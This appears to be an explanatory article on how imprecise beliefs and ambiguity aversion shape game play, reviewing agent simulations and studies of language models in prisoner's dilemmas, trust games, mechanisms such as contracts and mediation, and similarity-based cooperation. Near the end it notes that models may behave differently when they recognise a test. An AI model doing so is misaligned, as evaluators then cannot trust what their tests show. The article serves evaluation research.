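In the coordination games, each action was the only best reply to itself. Agents with the same belief set and the same rule chose the same action and so coordinated, except that two expected-payoff agents could draw different distributions and choose different actions. To test whether this fully explained why expected-payoff agents rarely survived, Galeazzi and Rich gave all of them in a game the same distribution. They still rarely survived, partly because they often coordinated on a poor outcome.

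In an example from the paper, two agents get 11, 12 or 13 each for matching on action I, II or III, and little or nothing otherwise. With completely open belief sets, maxmin agents choose II and regret-minimizing agents choose III. Expected-payoff agents that happen to think their partner is likely to choose I will choose it too, and get only 11 each, the lowest payoff for matching. An agent with an open belief set relies more on the payoffs because it has no strong prediction to follow.

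The comparison puts precise beliefs at a disadvantage, however. The expected-payoff agents drew their beliefs at random, and no agents in the simulations used the middle of the belief set. The belief sets also didn't depend on what others did, and no agent learned from experience. The results also depend on which rules are present. Galeazzi and Rich left one version of minimax regret out of the games because it usually led to the same actions as maxmin, so agents using the two rules would have supported each other.

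The meeting game falls outside the class of games in which ambiguity helped, because the best reply to Confirm is to go to a place. Two maxmin agents with open belief sets choose the same action in this game, but they choose Confirm, and each gets 1.

### Do language models avoid unjustifiable actions?

A language model can play a game from a written description, without training on that game or with its partner. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this ability to compare six models in the same games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and paired every model with every other, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

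The four main games differ in how many rounds of elimination they require.

| Game | What the agents choose | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 |
| Public goods game, three agents | Contribute to a shared fund or not | 1 |
| Trust game | One agent invests or not, the other shares the returns or not | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | A price from 2 to 5, with a bonus for the lower price | 3 |

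In the traveler's dilemma, choosing a price of 4 most of the time and 2 occasionally beats choosing 5, whatever the other agent does. Once 5 is eliminated, a mix of 3 and 2 beats 4 in the same way, and once 4 is eliminated, 2 beats 3.

When the models had no help in cooperating, all except GPT-4o almost always chose the one rationalizable action. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Almost none of the models' written reasoning mentioned trust or the common good.

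This is good evidence that the newer models avoid plainly dominated actions, but much weaker evidence that they do several steps of reasoning about others. A price of 2 guarantees a payoff of 2, while every other price might yield 0, so a cautious agent would choose 2 without thinking about its partner. Likewise, the investor in the trust game gets at least 4 by not investing and could get 0 by investing.

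Agents' choices in the four games also cannot show whether their beliefs are imprecise. Each game has only one rationalizable joint action, and it is the same whether agents have precise beliefs or follow Epstein's version of maxmin. CoopEval's stag hunt, included as a check, is more useful because hunting the stag and hunting a hare are both rationalizable. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag. Ambiguity aversion would explain this, but so would a precise belief that the partner is unreliable, or a mistake.

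### Changing what an agent needs to believe

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms to the games. In *repetition*, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In *reputation*, partners change every round, but each agent sees its partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows the histories of that partner's past partners. In *mediation*, agents may let a mediator act for them according to a published plan. In *contracts*, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

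The scores below run from 0 (the payoff when everyone defects) to 1 (the payoff when everyone cooperates). The last column shows the average score after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
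| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. Theory therefore does not predict the ranking, but it might depend on how much each mechanism requires an agent to believe about its partner.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Under a contract that makes a lone defector give 1.5 to its partner, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if its partner defects. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need a belief about what its partner will do. In this game, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least weakly dominant.

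Suppose a mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates gets 2 if its partner also delegates, and otherwise gets the same as if it had defected. An agent with precise beliefs should delegate if it sees any chance that its partner will, but a maxmin agent with an open belief set is indifferent, because both choices have a worst case of 1. Repetition requires more confidence in the partner, since cooperating benefits an agent only if the partner reciprocates later. Reputation requires an agent to guess how strangers will interpret its record.

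The models' reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about the other agents' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. The models also rewarded cooperation poorly, as they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests a related explanation, that contracts make the changed incentives easiest to see. He also warns that the experiments tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Reputation might have worked better with a shared norm for judging past behaviour, for example.

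### Telling models how similar they are

Models built in similar ways may tend to make the same choice, and Meulemans and colleagues argued that this tendency could justify cooperation. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told nine models how similar they were to a partner, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

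In the prisoner's dilemma, six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, and never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

Whether a similarity score could justify cooperating depends on what the agent assumes about its partner. The models most often assumed that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate if *b* is above 1/2. A few models assumed that the partner otherwise does the *opposite*, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2*b* and raises the threshold to 3/4. The score alone doesn't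 determine which assumption is right. Both calculations also treat the agent's choice as evidence about its partner's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject this step, in line with standard game theory.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. An agent considering a switch to another policy assumes that each partner will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current policy. This gives Nash equilibrium at *b* = 0 and the policy that is best if everyone adopts it at *b* = 1. For values between 0 and 1, each of *n* agents gets within R(1 − *b*^(n−1)) of that best payoff, where R is the range of payoffs in the game. If R is 3 and *b* is 0.9, each agent's payoff falls short of the best by at most 0.3 with two agents and 0.57 with three. The models also cooperated less when they had more than one partner.

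These experiments mostly gave the models a single number, which tests a precise belief about similarity. A maxmin agent that knew only that *b* was between 0.4 and 0.9 would defect, because cooperating would have a worst case of 0.8. The study came closest to testing ambiguity when it told the models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 still cooperated sometimes. A maxmin agent that knew nothing about *b* would defect, but the models may have taken the mention of a score as a hint that they were similar to their partners.

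The models' cooperation also depended little on whether the score was good evidence. Kundu and colleagues computed scores from benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality, and the choice of benchmark hardly affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models instead judged similarity by reading a partner's reasoning, they consistently rated other models as highly similar. Such an agent may choose a best reply to its belief about its partner, but it has little reason to hold that belief.

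### A more direct test

A tester could use the meeting game to separate ambiguity aversion from other reasons for caution. In one version, the tester would tell a model the exact chance that Column goes to A, trying several values between 0.1 and 0.8. In another, the tester would say only that the chance lies in that range. At every exact value, going to one of the two places is worth at least 2 on average, so a model that confirms is avoiding risk or making a mistake. If the model confirms more often when it knows only the range, ambiguity aversion is a likely reason.

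The tester could also ask the model for its belief and check whether its action is a best reply to that belief. In *Beyond Successful Play*, GPT-5.4 was much better at using correct probabilities than at forming its own, so a model might pass this check and still have a badly mistaken belief.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to distrust any such result. Language models' choices can change with the wording of a game, classic games are probably in their training data, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The article recommends studying separate properties of agents across many tasks, including what an agent assumes about partners it knows nothing about. For the meeting game, a tester could change the story, the payoffs and the order of the options, and check whether the model still confirms more often when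 it is given only the range.
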